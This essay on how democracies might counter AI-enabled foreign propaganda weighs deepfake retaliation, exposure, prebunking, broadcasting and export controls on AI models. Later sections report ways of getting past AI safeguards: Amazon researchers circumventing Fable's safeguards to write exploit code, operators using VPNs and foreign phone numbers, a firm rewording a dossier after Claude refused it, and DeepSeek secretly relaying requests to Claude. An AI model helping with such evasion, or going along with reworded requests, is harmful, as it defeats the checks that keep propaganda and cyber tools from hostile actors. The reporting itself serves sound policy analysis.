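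A fake can backfire even when it supports a true claim. Some of the people Byman and colleagues interviewed would accept a fake image of a mass grave if there was compelling evidence of the killings and anyone filming the real grave would be risking their life. But if someone exposed the image as fake, the killers could use it to argue that there had never been a grave. A government could avoid this by clearly labelling the image as a reconstruction, as documentary makers do.

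Doubt can also hurt honest speakers. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* describes a video address in which the president of Gabon appeared stiff and expressionless. Critics suspected a deepfake and questioned his ability to rule, and soldiers attempted a coup. The video may have been genuine, and the president may simply have been ill.

A defender of deception could reply that rivals have already made video hard to trust, so a few synthetic American videos would hardly change how people feel about video in general. The Cipher Brief's *The Last Undefended Perimeter* counts more than 110 synthetic videos that Iran deployed in the spring of 2026. The reply seems right, but a government caught faking evidence gives people a reason to doubt that government in particular. This matters most when it has evidence that nobody else can supply, such as satellite images or intercepted calls.

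### A game with invented numbers

A simple game illustrates how these harms affect the choice. A democracy and a rival each decide whether to deceive the other's public, and each wants as many points as possible. The last column subtracts 3 points from the democracy's score whenever it deceives, to account for the damage to its own credibility and institutions.

| What happens | Rival's points | Democracy's points | Democracy's points after the damage |
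|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the democracy deceives | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Only the rival deceives | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both deceive | 1 | 1 | -2 |

Without the damage, the democracy does better by deceiving, whatever the rival does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival deceives. The same is true for the rival, so both deceive and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it shows why replying in kind is so tempting.

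With the damage included, the democracy does better by holding back, whatever the rival does. It gets 3 points instead of 2 if the rival holds back, and 0 instead of -2 if the rival deceives. The rival suffers no such damage, so it goes on deceiving and the democracy gets 0. That is worse than if both sides held back, but better than if the democracy copied the rival.

This result depends on how much damage exposure does. Against a rival that deceives, restraint is the better choice only if that damage exceeds 1 point. Someone who favours retaliation can accept the rest of the game but think the damage would be small. This disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has measured how much exposure harms a government.

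The democracy can also try to change the rival's choice. The rival deceives because it gets 5 points for deceiving and only 3 for holding back. If the democracy cuts the payoff from deception by more than 2 points, the rival does better by holding back, and both sides get 3. Closing fake accounts quickly or warning the audience in advance might be enough, and neither requires deception.

Retaliation looks better if the two sides play many rounds. Suppose the democracy threatens to deceive in every round after the rival first does so. A rival that deceives would get 5 points instead of 3 in that round, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round. A patient rival would hold back if it believed the threat. But carrying out the threat would give the democracy -2 points a round instead of 0, so the rival might not believe it. And if censors keep the retaliation from reaching the rival's public, the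 rival would keep getting close to 5 points a round.

### Deceiving soldiers, thieves and rulers

The arguments for restraint are weakest when the public isn't the target. Brandt objects to covert campaigns that target public debate, an objection that doesn't cover armies tricking each other. The law of war allows ruses, including decoys and fake orders that appear to come from the enemy's own side. It forbids perfidy, or abusing the protection the law offers, for example by inviting enemy soldiers to meet the Red Cross and then ambushing them. A deepfake could be used for either. Even when a ruse is lawful, armies must take constant care to spare civilians.

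One of the five invented crises involves a drug company that expects hackers to steal its designs. It creates convincing fakes that don't work, so that a thief will waste time and money on them. All but one of the interviewees were enthusiastic. The fakes are likely to fool only the people who break in, since nobody else has to see them. There is still some risk. In a variation on the case, a foreign company builds a missile from a stolen fake design, and it blows up and kills six employees. All but one of the interviewees accepted that the thief would be to blame.

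Deceiving a ruler is riskier. Even if a fake video were shown only to Vladimir Putin, his response could affect millions of people. One interviewee also feared that an article would reveal months or years later how an American president had fooled Putin. That could make people doubt real evidence in the next crisis.

Genocide is the hardest case for anyone who would never deceive the public. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process*, imagine a fake video in which extremist leaders tell their followers not to use violence. The video would deceive ordinary people, but it might save their neighbours' lives. Refusing on principle could mean letting people die to protect a government's credibility, which is hard to defend if the fake would work. But the leaders could deny the video within minutes. *Government Use of Deepfakes* suggests that in a similar case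 it might be wiser to publish true evidence of a leader's plans, perhaps through the country's mobile phone network, because the leader would find that harder to refute.

### Approving deception case by case

Byman and his co-authors favour a middle position, in which a group from across the government would review any proposed exception to a general rule against deepfakes.

The model for this is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the US government uses to decide what to do about software flaws that a program's maker doesn't know about. Suppose the FBI finds such a flaw in Microsoft Word. It tells a secretariat, usually run by the National Security Agency (NSA), which notifies ten agencies within one business day. The NSA may want to exploit the flaw to get into the computers at an Iranian drone factory. The Pentagon uses Word too, so some of its officials may want Microsoft to fix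 the flaw before Iran learns about it. If the agencies can't agree, they vote, and any agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

A process for reviewing proposed deepfakes would reveal similar conflicts, at least within the government. *The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process* gives the example of a military plan to release a fake video before an invasion like that of Ukraine, in which Putin boasts that he can fool his own people and doesn't care how many Russians die. One agency might say that the video would do more damage after the war had begun. Another might object that it would discredit later American footage of real Russian atrocities. Others might ask whether it would mislead Americans or whether it would work at all.

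*Government Use of Deepfakes* proposes a commission to review planned deepfakes, chaired by a senior official from the National Security Council. Its members would come from the defence, justice, state and treasury departments and the office of the director of national intelligence, and might include someone from civil society with a security clearance. The commission would consider whether the deepfake would work, who would see it, whom it might harm, whether it was legal, whom it depicted, what it was for, and whether anyone could trace it. The president would then have to approve it, but could delegate this during a war. Officials might eventually approve some categories in advance.

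The main advantage is that people who would have to deal with the consequences get a say before the operation starts. Diplomats had no effective say over the vaccine campaign. The proposal still has several gaps:

- **It covers only deepfakes.** A commission for deepfakes might never have seen the vaccine campaign, which relied on fake accounts, so the review should depend on whether an operation deceives people and not on the technology it uses.
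- **Agencies might get around it.** The former White House lawyer said that if the president had already approved a covert action, the CIA alone would decide whether to use deepfakes in it.
- **Nobody represents the people being deceived.** The member from civil society would speak for the public at home. The commission would ask about harm to foreign civilians, but none of its members would have the job of defending them.
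- **Outsiders can't easily judge the model.** Most of what they know about the Vulnerabilities Equities Process comes from one document that the government released in 2017.

Reviewing each case separately also hides the cumulative risk. A commission could approve ten operations because each had only a 10 percent chance of exposure, without discussing the 65 percent chance that at least one would be exposed. To avoid this, it would have to consider each new proposal together with the operations it had already approved.

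## What can democracies do without deception?

Most of the tools democracies use against influence operations deceive nobody, so they would not need to go before such a commission. A government can expose an operation, disrupt it, rebut it, or get true information to people whose rulers want to keep it from them. Supporters often cite how fast, funny or infuriating these tools are. Researchers have less often measured how the tools affect what audiences believe or do, and the effects they found were usually modest.

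### Exposing lies and warning of them

In 1983 the Patriot, a pro-Soviet newspaper in India that often printed material from the KGB, reported that the US military had created the AIDS virus as a weapon. An official Soviet weekly picked up the story two years later. In 1987 alone it appeared more than 40 times in the Soviet-controlled press, and media in over 80 countries repeated it in 30 languages.

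Much of the American response came from the Active Measures Working Group, a part-time interagency committee with no budget. ("Active measures" was the Soviet name for disinformation, forgeries and similar operations.) The Wilson Center calls the group's method "Report-Analyze-Publicize". *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012) credits much of the group's success to its taking on only cases that it could expose convincingly with unclassified or declassified evidence.

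The group's report on the AIDS story and other Soviet falsehoods came out in the summer of 1987 and attracted little attention. That October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, held up a heavily marked copy in a meeting with George Shultz, the US secretary of state, and complained that it amounted to "nourishing hatred". Shultz, who hadn't read it, refused to apologise. Within days the Soviet Union promised to disavow the AIDS story.

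Exposure has rarely made a government back down so visibly. But Gorbachev also wanted arms control and better relations with Washington, and the US was refusing to cooperate on AIDS research while the story continued. A leader who wanted nothing from the Americans could have ignored the report. The retreat came four years after the first article, and an American official was still answering versions of the story in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

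Schoen and Lamb write that the group made lying diplomatically embarrassing for a Soviet government that had begun to care about its reputation. That is easier to believe than their claim that the group's work helped to bankrupt the Soviet Union, which goes too far. They drew partly on interviews with the group's members, who had reason to remember it fondly.

Success didn't protect the group. According to one well-placed source, Shultz came home annoyed about the row and told his staff not to produce another such report, so Congress gave the job to the US Information Agency. Robert Hanssen, whom the FBI later sent to the meetings as its liaison, was spying for the Soviets. The group faded away after the Cold War, and the US government had to relearn much of the group's work before closing its own newer units in 2025.

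In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American and British governments tried to expose Russian deception before it happened. In January the US said that Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack on its own proxy forces in eastern Ukraine. Britain named a politician it said Moscow was considering as a puppet leader in Kyiv. In early February the US said that Russia was planning a fake video of a Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners. When a reporter asked for evidence, the State Department's spokesman offered only the government's statement.

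The warnings didn't stop the invasion, but they may have made its pretexts less convincing. Russian-backed forces released staged videos that February, and independent investigators quickly found flaws in them. The investigators might have done so without the warnings, though, and nobody has measured how much the warnings changed what the public believed. The invasion itself did the most to make the warnings credible. If Vladimir Putin had called it off, they would have looked like scaremongering.

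The main weakness of publishing intelligence is that a government usually can't show its evidence without revealing how it got it, so it has to rely on its reputation. The false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 damaged the reputation of the United States. In April 2022 NBC News reported that American officials had released some wartime intelligence in which they had little confidence, including a warning that Russia might be preparing to use chemical weapons. Releasing uncertain intelligence can lose a government trust even if it doesn't lie, so it should say how sure it is.

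AI companies now also expose operations in their threat reports. Brandt points out that these companies can watch operators debug code and write performance reviews of their own campaigns, which social media companies and governments don't normally see. She wants AI companies to report more systematically. Regular reports in a common format would make it harder for a company to publish only the cases that flatter it, and would let researchers compare one year with the next, which they can't do with a selection of notable cases.

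Publishing can also give an obscure campaign an audience it didn't have. If an operation has hardly any readers, a company could close the accounts, warn other companies privately, and describe the case later in a report that doesn't repeat the campaign's slogans. But silence about the Talarico video would not have protected anyone, because it had hundreds of thousands of viewers within a day.

### Cutting an operator off

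Cyber Command's reported attack on the Internet Research Agency in 2018 is a best case for disruption. It cut the troll farm's internet access around the day of the midterm elections, when a false story about closed polling stations could have kept people from voting before anyone corrected it. Brandt says measures like this won't solve the problem, but they slow an operation down and force it to rebuild.

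Rebuilding doesn't necessarily take long. By March 2020 Facebook and Twitter were removing accounts that people in Ghana and Nigeria had run on behalf of Russians linked to the agency. There is no public estimate of how many posts the outage prevented or how many voters it protected. If a troll farm posts at a steady rate for the 100 days before an election, taking it offline for three days removes only 3 percent of its posts. That is still worth doing if those are the three most dangerous days.

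The agency was also an unusually easy target because so many of its staff worked in one place. A contractor whose AI agents run on rented servers in several countries could move the agents within hours, and an attack on those servers might disrupt innocent customers or anger the countries that host them. Disruption therefore works best when a government has a specific date to protect and has found equipment that the operator can't quickly replace.

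### Replying quickly

Taiwan's government is famous for answering false stories within hours, often with a joke. In February 2020 people began hoarding toilet paper because of a rumour that factories were using its raw material to make masks. The government published a cartoon of the premier, Su Tseng-chang, wiggling his bottom, with a caption saying that everyone has only one. It also explained that toilet paper and masks use different materials from different places. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, said the panic buying died down within a day or two.

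The cartoon probably helped, but panic buying also ends when people have full cupboards and can see new stock on the shelves. Nobody compared people who saw the cartoon with similar people who didn't. The rumour was also easier to rebut than most, since the government knew the facts and shoppers could check them at the nearest supermarket. The cartoon made fun of the premier, so it didn't insult the people who had believed the rumour.

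In September 2025, France's foreign ministry opened an X account called French Response. It answers false claims about France with facts, sarcasm and memes, and some of its targets have been American politicians. Its replies can be rude, but the ministry runs the account openly, so it isn't copying deceptive influence operations. The only public measures of its effect are views, likes and followers, and most of these may come from people who already agree with the ministry. Nobody has shown that the account changed the minds of people who believed the false claims. Mocking a claim also shows it to the account's followers.

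There is better evidence for prebunking, which means showing people how a manipulative technique works before they meet it. In 2022, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues reported a large test on YouTube in which short video adverts explained tricks such as scapegoating. Some viewers got a one-question quiz within about a day, and they were about 5 percent better at recognising the trick than people who hadn't seen the video.

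That is a small gain, but adverts are cheap and can reach millions of people. The quiz tested only whether viewers could spot a technique shortly afterwards, not whether they would reject a real campaign weeks later. Prebunking can also make people too suspicious. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed studies of prebunking games in 2023, they found that the games mainly made players more likely to call any news false, including true news. If a ministry made people in the port doubt everything, they would doubt its own signed rebuttal as well as the rival's video.

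Crowd-written notes are the best-measured form of rebuttal. On X, volunteers can propose a note that corrects or adds context to a post, and the note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Slaughter and colleagues studied about 40,000 posts in 2025. Once a note appeared, the post got 46 percent fewer reposts than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12 percent, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

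Since 2025 X has also let AI programs propose notes, while people still decide which ones appear. This can save the hours it takes someone to notice and research a post, but readers still have to wait for the raters to agree. Uren notes that a coordinated group can exploit that stage and keep a note from appearing by making opinion look divided. He also points out that the notes check individual posts and don't identify the campaign behind them. Marco Rubio's cable recommended Community Notes to embassies that no longer had a central office to identify such campaigns.

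### When the opponent is joking

All these forms of rebuttal need a claim to rebut. A fact-checker could not usefully answer Iran's joke about losing the keys to the Strait of Hormuz, for example, because it was not meant literally.

This kind of humour is also harder for a large country to use. Brandt argues that it works better for underdogs, and the United States can't credibly claim to be one. Taiwan can joke about rumours from a much larger neighbour, and its premier can joke about himself. An American general who made fun of a country he was bombing would probably alienate the audience he wanted to win over.

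Some of the jokes also work because they touch on real divisions. Brandt lists American arguments about race, Israel and the Jeffrey Epstein files among those that Iran exploited. A clever reply from an embassy would not settle those arguments. She would leave the jokes alone, go after the hidden parts of Iran's network, and use true information to shift attention to Iranian repression, a subject on which the regime is weak. This may not win back the people who enjoyed the jokes, and Brandt doesn't measure whether it would.

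### What AI adds, and what human control requires

AI can help with each of these tasks. It can detect when hundreds of accounts post the same claim, translate a correction, and draft replies faster than a press office could. In experiments, chatbots have also reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but mostly when they had good evidence, which may not exist in the first hours of a crisis.

van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025), who work for Dutch and Australian defence research bodies, describe a case in which it didn't. In April 2024 a man killed six people at a Sydney shopping centre. For about 14 hours, social media users wrongly named a local student as the attacker. Antisemitic and pro-Kremlin accounts helped to spread the claim. The student's name received about 72,000 mentions, though many of these came from people trying to correct it.

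An AI system might have detected within minutes that a few accounts were naming the same student as the attacker. But until the police identified the attacker, the system could honestly have replied only that they hadn't named anyone. The television outlet 7 News then repeated the false claim. A system that treated established news outlets as reliable might have told people in twenty languages that the student was guilty.

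The usual safeguard is for a person to approve what the AI writes. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that this isn't enough, because people easily accept a machine's advice and the machine has already selected what they see. A heavy workload makes this worse. If an AI drafts 600 replies an hour and one official has to approve them all, she has six seconds for each. The government will be able to say that a human was in control, even though she will approve nearly everything.

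A ministry could instead apply human judgement before the AI writes any replies. For the frigate video, officials would agree on a short list of facts, such as the ship's position that day, and attach the evidence for each. The AI could shorten, translate and rearrange these facts, but a person would have to review any reply that needed a new one. A reviewer who reads the language would check a sample of the translations, since an official who can't read a Tagalog reply can't meaningfully approve it. The reviewer would also need the power to stop the whole system immediately.

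Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that a defender should be completely transparent about its identity and intentions, because hiding them is part of what makes a message manipulative. Each reply should therefore say that it comes from the government and that a machine wrote it. A public log would let outsiders find errors, and a named official should answer for them. The researchers also want the overseers of such systems to be people the community trusts, which may rule out soldiers in many countries.

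The researchers rank possible countermeasures by risk, using ideas from a workshop with ten experts. Detecting hostile accounts, banning people and deleting posts are high-risk because mistakes directly harm innocent users. Slowing a post's spread and educating users are medium-risk, so the researchers would try those first. Their ranking is less convincing on retaliation. They call an enemy's psychological manipulation an extreme risk but a democracy's retaliatory attacks only a high one, on the grounds that these would deter the enemy, even though the people targeted would be affected in much the same way.

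### Reaching people behind a censor

Rebuttal and disruption leave the initiative with the opponent. A democracy can also take the initiative honestly, by broadcasting under its own name, paying for tools that get around censorship, and supporting exiled journalists. The best-known tool is the virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a server abroad so that the censor can't easily see or block what they read.

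The case for doing more of this is partly based on how autocrats react to it. The 2026 Just Security article *Authoritarians Keep Telling Us What They Fear. We Should Listen* describes research that used software to score how positive or negative state media and official statements from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were. The researchers found that these governments responded more angrily to challenges to their control of information than to sanctions, diplomacy or military exercises. For example, criticism of Russian censorship drew a more hostile response than a NATO exercise in the Baltics.

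The researchers' data on two Chinese state newspapers run to the end of 2022 and show how the comparison works. Reporters Without Borders and Freedom House are campaign groups that criticise Chinese censorship. Han Kuang is Taiwan's main military exercise.

| What the article mentions | Negative articles in Global Times | Negative articles in People's Daily |
|---|---|---|
| Anything (all articles) | 37.7% | 34.6% |
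| Reporters Without Borders | 86.3% | 86.1% |
| Freedom House | 62.3% | 41.7% |
| Han Kuang exercises | 62.9% | 75.0% |
| Economic sanctions | 52.7% | 54.4% |

The researchers found that criticism from groups such as Reporters Without Borders and Freedom House drew the most negative coverage on average, but the table suggests that the result depends a good deal on which group is speaking. Reporters Without Borders got by far the most negative coverage, while People's Daily was much more negative about Taiwan's exercises than about Freedom House.

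Even a consistent result would show only what these governments say. The Chinese articles were all in English, so they show what Beijing tells foreigners, not its own people. Software that scores words may also rate an article about jailed reporters as negative because the subject is grim. Governments can also answer a military exercise or a sanction by sending ships or imposing sanctions of their own, whereas they usually answer criticism only with words. The researchers suggest that a nearby exercise may suit an autocrat, because it supports his claim that the country is under threat.

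An angry response also doesn't show that the criticism will change what a government does. A government can denounce a report on its censorship every year and keep censoring, and its citizens may never hear of the report. The Just Security article says in one place that these tools "'work' in terms of generating negativity", but elsewhere makes the less careful claim that they are effective for deterring or punishing authoritarian states. The Chinese data don't cover broadcasting, because the researchers left out Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, whose effects they couldn't separate from other causes.

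North Korea's behavior is stronger evidence of fear because it has acted as well as complained. Over the past 25 years it has shelled South Korean loudspeakers and fired at balloons carrying leaflets, while according to the article it has never responded to sanctions with force. This suggests that the regime takes the leaflets seriously. It also shows that sending them can get people shot at, but not that they changed what North Koreans think.

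The people who receive the information take the greatest risk. Kim Jong Un has increased the punishments for importing, sharing or watching foreign media. The Just Security article accepts that repression may fall on local people and says democracies should be ready to support and shelter them, including as refugees. That might help a Russian journalist who can reach the border, but it would do little for a North Korean family caught with a South Korean film. A government that offers foreign media should tell people plainly what they risk, and shouldn't count their arrests as a sign that its programme is working.

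### Whether access changes minds

Yuyu Chen and David Yang studied what happens when censored people gain access to outside information. Their 18-month experiment, published in 2019, included about 1,800 university students in Beijing, some of whom got free tools for getting around the censor. About half of those students never used the tools, and the rest spent almost no time on foreign news. The researchers then temporarily offered some of them small rewards for answering questions about stories in the foreign press. Those students kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped, and they became more critical of the Chinese government.

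This is direct evidence that uncensored news can change opinions in a closed society without anyone having to lie. It also shows that a VPN alone may achieve very little. People need a reason to use it for politics, and a government that funds the tool but nothing worth reading may mostly be funding access to entertainment. The findings may not apply more widely, because the Beijing students were younger and better educated than most Chinese people, and taking part in a university experiment is safer than taking part in a foreign government's programme.

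Entertainment can even help the regime. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden couldn't because the signal was too weak. Kern and Hainmueller compared the two groups in a 2009 study and found that those who could watch were more satisfied with life under communism. West German television probably gave them an escape in the evenings. It wasn't designed to weaken the East German government, so a station like Radio Free Europe might have had a different effect, but the result suggests that outside media doesn't always undermine a dictatorship.

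There is impressive testimony that Western broadcasting helped opposition movements. When Lech Wałęsa, the leader of Poland's Solidarity movement, was asked how much Radio Free Europe had mattered to it, he replied, "Can you imagine the earth without the sun?" Václav Havel, the dissident who became Czechoslovakia's president, credited Western stations with helping to start the revolution there. Both men were well placed to judge what the broadcasts meant to activists, but it was harder for them to know what would have happened without the broadcasts. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that the long-term effects of controlling information on public opinion and regime survival remain unsettled.

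Exiled journalists have an advantage over foreign officials because they know the language, jokes and complaints of the people they write for. The Just Security article notes that Radio Free Europe hired mainly émigrés so that it would sound like a local station that happened to be abroad. It recommends helping people, such as the mothers of dead Russian soldiers, say what their government forbids, rather than inventing messages for them. AI translation doesn't remove the exiles' advantage, because a fluent text can still miss what people in a particular town are angry about.

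But foreign money creates a risk for these journalists. Russia has declared the exiled outlet Meduza "undesirable", so Russians who help it can face prosecution. Hiding a grant would give the authorities a scandal to reveal later. A funder can reduce the danger by disclosing its grants, leaving all editorial decisions to the journalists, and making sure that no outlet depends on a single government. American broadcasters recently found out how quickly a government can withdraw its funding.

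### The American broadcasters after 2025

On 14 March 2025 President Trump ordered deep cuts to the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which oversees Voice of America and funds Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia. Voice of America, which had been publishing in 49 languages, stopped broadcasting the next day. The agency put 1,042 employees on leave and cancelled Radio Free Europe's grant.

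Radio Free Europe sued, and Axios' *USAGM withdraws termination of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty grant* (2025) reports that the agency reversed the cancellation within two weeks. The money was slow to arrive. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US switches off satellite transmission of Radio Free Europe to Russia* (2025) reports that the station had an audience of almost 50 million people in 27 languages when its staff began going on reduced pay. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) also reports that the European Union gave the station €5.5 million in May to keep it from closing.

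Radio Free Europe was still publishing in November 2026, but with fewer language services. Its Hungarian service, which had investigated and criticised Viktor Orbán's government, closed at the end of 2025, according to Koldomasov and Prysiazhniuk (2026). The Romanian and Bulgarian services closed on 31 March 2026. Courthouse News Service's *Radio Free Europe closes in Bulgaria, Romania* (2026) cites staff who blamed the lack of American funding. Romania had annulled a presidential election because of a suspected influence campaign fifteen months before the Romanian service closed.

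Other parts of the system have partly recovered. The Open Technology Fund, which pays for tools to get around censorship, regained its funding after suing, according to *Trump administration restores funding for Radio Free Europe*. Reuters' *Radio Free Asia Resumes Broadcasts into China with New Funding* (2026) reports that Radio Free Asia returned to the air in February 2026, after Congress passed a new funding bill.

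Voice of America has recovered much less. In March 2026 federal judge Royce Lamberth ordered the government to undo the cuts. Seven months later VOA was working in only eight languages, according to the campaign group Save VOA's *Timeline of the VOA shutdown*. Its main English website restarted on 5 October after almost 19 months, with features translated from the other services, but VOA had no English broadcasts. In September the State Department's inspector general found that VOA's parent agency couldn't show it had properly weighed the costs and benefits of its changes, most of which it had made within a single day.

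On 10 November a federal appeals court ruled that officials had illegally fired Voice of America's director, Michael Abramowitz. Only an independent, bipartisan board can approve such a dismissal, according to *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2026). Congress created this protection to give listeners some reason to believe a station the American government pays for. Administration officials had justified dismantling the broadcasters partly by objecting to their reporting.

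A government that wants the benefit of an independent broadcaster has to accept such reporting. Brandt sees this openness as a sign of strength, and thinks honest coverage of America's failings may appeal to people in countries struggling to consolidate their democracies. Sarah Rogers, whom Trump nominated to run the agency, told senators in July that she was open to restoring more languages but gave few details.

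Russian and Chinese state media celebrated the cuts to the broadcasters in 2025, but their reactions, whether favorable or hostile, are weak evidence of the broadcasters' influence. The closures could give researchers a better test, since some language services stopped while others continued. Researchers could compare what the two audiences knew about the news before and after the closures, at least in countries where people can answer a survey safely.

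## Can controls on AI models keep the capability from hostile states?

Another honest response is to keep the best AI models away from the states that misuse them. In June 2026 the United States showed that it could make a company cut off foreigners' access to a commercial AI model within hours, although propaganda doesn't seem to have been the reason.

Since then the US government has influenced when companies release their most advanced models, and to whom. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) lists basic facts that outsiders still didn't know in October, including which models the government's arrangements cover and whether companies may share those models with other governments. A system built to keep the capability from hostile states would have to settle both points, since it would need to deny access to Russia but still allow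 it for Estonia.

### Four places to cut off access

A government or company can restrict the chips that run AI, a model's weights, online access to the model, or what users may do with it. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a private copy. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download.

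| What the control restricts | What it can stop | How an influence operator can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Training large models, or running them for millions of users | Run a small model on ordinary hardware |
| Weights | Taking a private copy of a closed model | Download an open-weight model |
| Online access | Using a model on the developer's servers | Use a VPN, a foreign phone number or a reseller |
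| Permitted use | Particular requests, such as a plan to smear a politician | Reword the request or switch models |

Online access is the most legally awkward case. When someone in Tehran uses an American chatbot, the weights stay on the company's servers and only text crosses the border. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that US export law hasn't traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access.

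Export law covers information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes some of what a model writes, such as material that helps with a cyberattack. It would be much harder to stretch the law to cover an invented story about a frigate.

### From the diffusion rule to the Anthropic order

The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration added controls on model weights through the AI diffusion rule. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the rule covered the weights of certain closed models but exempted any model whose weights were public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to start complying. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that the Commerce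 Department doesn't enforce the control on weights.

On 12 June 2026 the department went further and told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

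Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, traces the order to researchers at Amazon who got past Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. Access returned on 1 July, but the department kept the right to reimpose the order.

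OpenAI soon faced a milder version. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers, and a broad release had to wait until July. An executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, argues that companies could hardly refuse such requests after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

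The government reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for these releases in August but didn't publish it. The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release information about it. In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* counted three major proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. For now, the US controls its most advanced models mainly through private requests, backed by an export power that it has used against one company.

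Because of this secrecy, a control meant to protect citizens from foreign propaganda could give their own government hidden influence over what chatbots tell them. The Center for American Progress points out that officials who can privately delay a model's release could also demand changes to what it tells people. It gives no evidence that officials have done so, but the administration has already issued an order against "woke AI".

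### Was propaganda ever the reason?

Officials have not publicly given influence operations as one of their main reasons for controlling AI models. When the White House announced the diffusion rule, it cited weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. CEPA's *Curbing Code*, which covers the debate before the rule, mentions deepfakes, but only alongside biological weapons and military uses of AI.

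The reasons for the Anthropic order are harder to establish because the government published neither the order nor its grounds, Just Security reported at the time. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific national security rationale, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said Fable could help make a cyber weapon work. The head of the export control bureau told Congress only that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global reports. The June executive order also focuses on hacking. Officials select the models it covers by testing their cyber capabilities, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

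The U.S. government has cited AI propaganda when sanctioning the people who produce it. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, from 31 December 2024, names the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow. Russian military intelligence, the GRU, paid the group to produce deepfakes and false stories about American candidates and to maintain at least 100 websites. The sanctions freeze any U.S. assets the group has and bar Americans from dealing with it, but they don't restrict any AI model.

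### A server in an apartment

The same Moscow group shows why restricting models might achieve little. It built its own server to run its AI tools because foreign hosting companies would have blocked it. The GRU helped pay for the server and the rent on the apartment that housed it.

Propaganda text needs very little computing power. Suppose a gaming computer runs a small open-weight model that writes 30 words a second. A 600-word article takes 20 seconds, so in roughly 50 hours the computer could write as many articles as LKM, the French agency with about 70 fake news sites. Limits on the sale of the most advanced chips to China or Russia wouldn't prevent that. The operator also wouldn't lose much persuasive power by using a small model, judging by the experiments in which tenfold increases in computing power added less than two points.

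Operators have also got round restrictions on commercial models. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but Russian operators used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but the three Iranian propaganda bodies it caught used VPNs and foreign phone numbers. When Claude identified one of the Istanbul firm's dossiers as political defamation, the firm negotiated blander wording and carried on.

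Refusals don't necessarily stop an operation either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. According to CyberScoop, the user's status reports mentioned Chinese models such as DeepSeek running on local machines, and the group probably used a different model to prepare the campaign.

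The evidence that Russia uses Chinese AI for propaganda is weaker than it first appears. Vlahčević Lisinski (2026) writes in *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* that an October 2025 OpenAI report found Russian-linked actors using DeepSeek in influence campaigns. But that report's case study of a Russian campaign, *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), describes attempts to make videos with other companies' AI tools, which may not have been Chinese. Some Russian propagandists probably do use free and capable Chinese models, but this is a guess based on convenience.

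There is better evidence of Russians using DeepSeek for other work. Anthropic found requests to DeepSeek from an IT operator handling data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry. DeepSeek had secretly passed the requests on to Claude. The operator, who had chosen a Chinese model, was therefore getting answers from an American one in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its services.

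None of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report used Fable or Mythos. This fits the idea that propagandists don't need the strongest models, but it doesn't prove it. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026. Fable was still new in June, and Mythos was never open to the general public, so some operators might have used these models if they'd had access.

### Copying a model through its answers

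A state can also benefit from a closed American model indirectly, through distillation. In this process, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude covertly and without permission, often through fake accounts.

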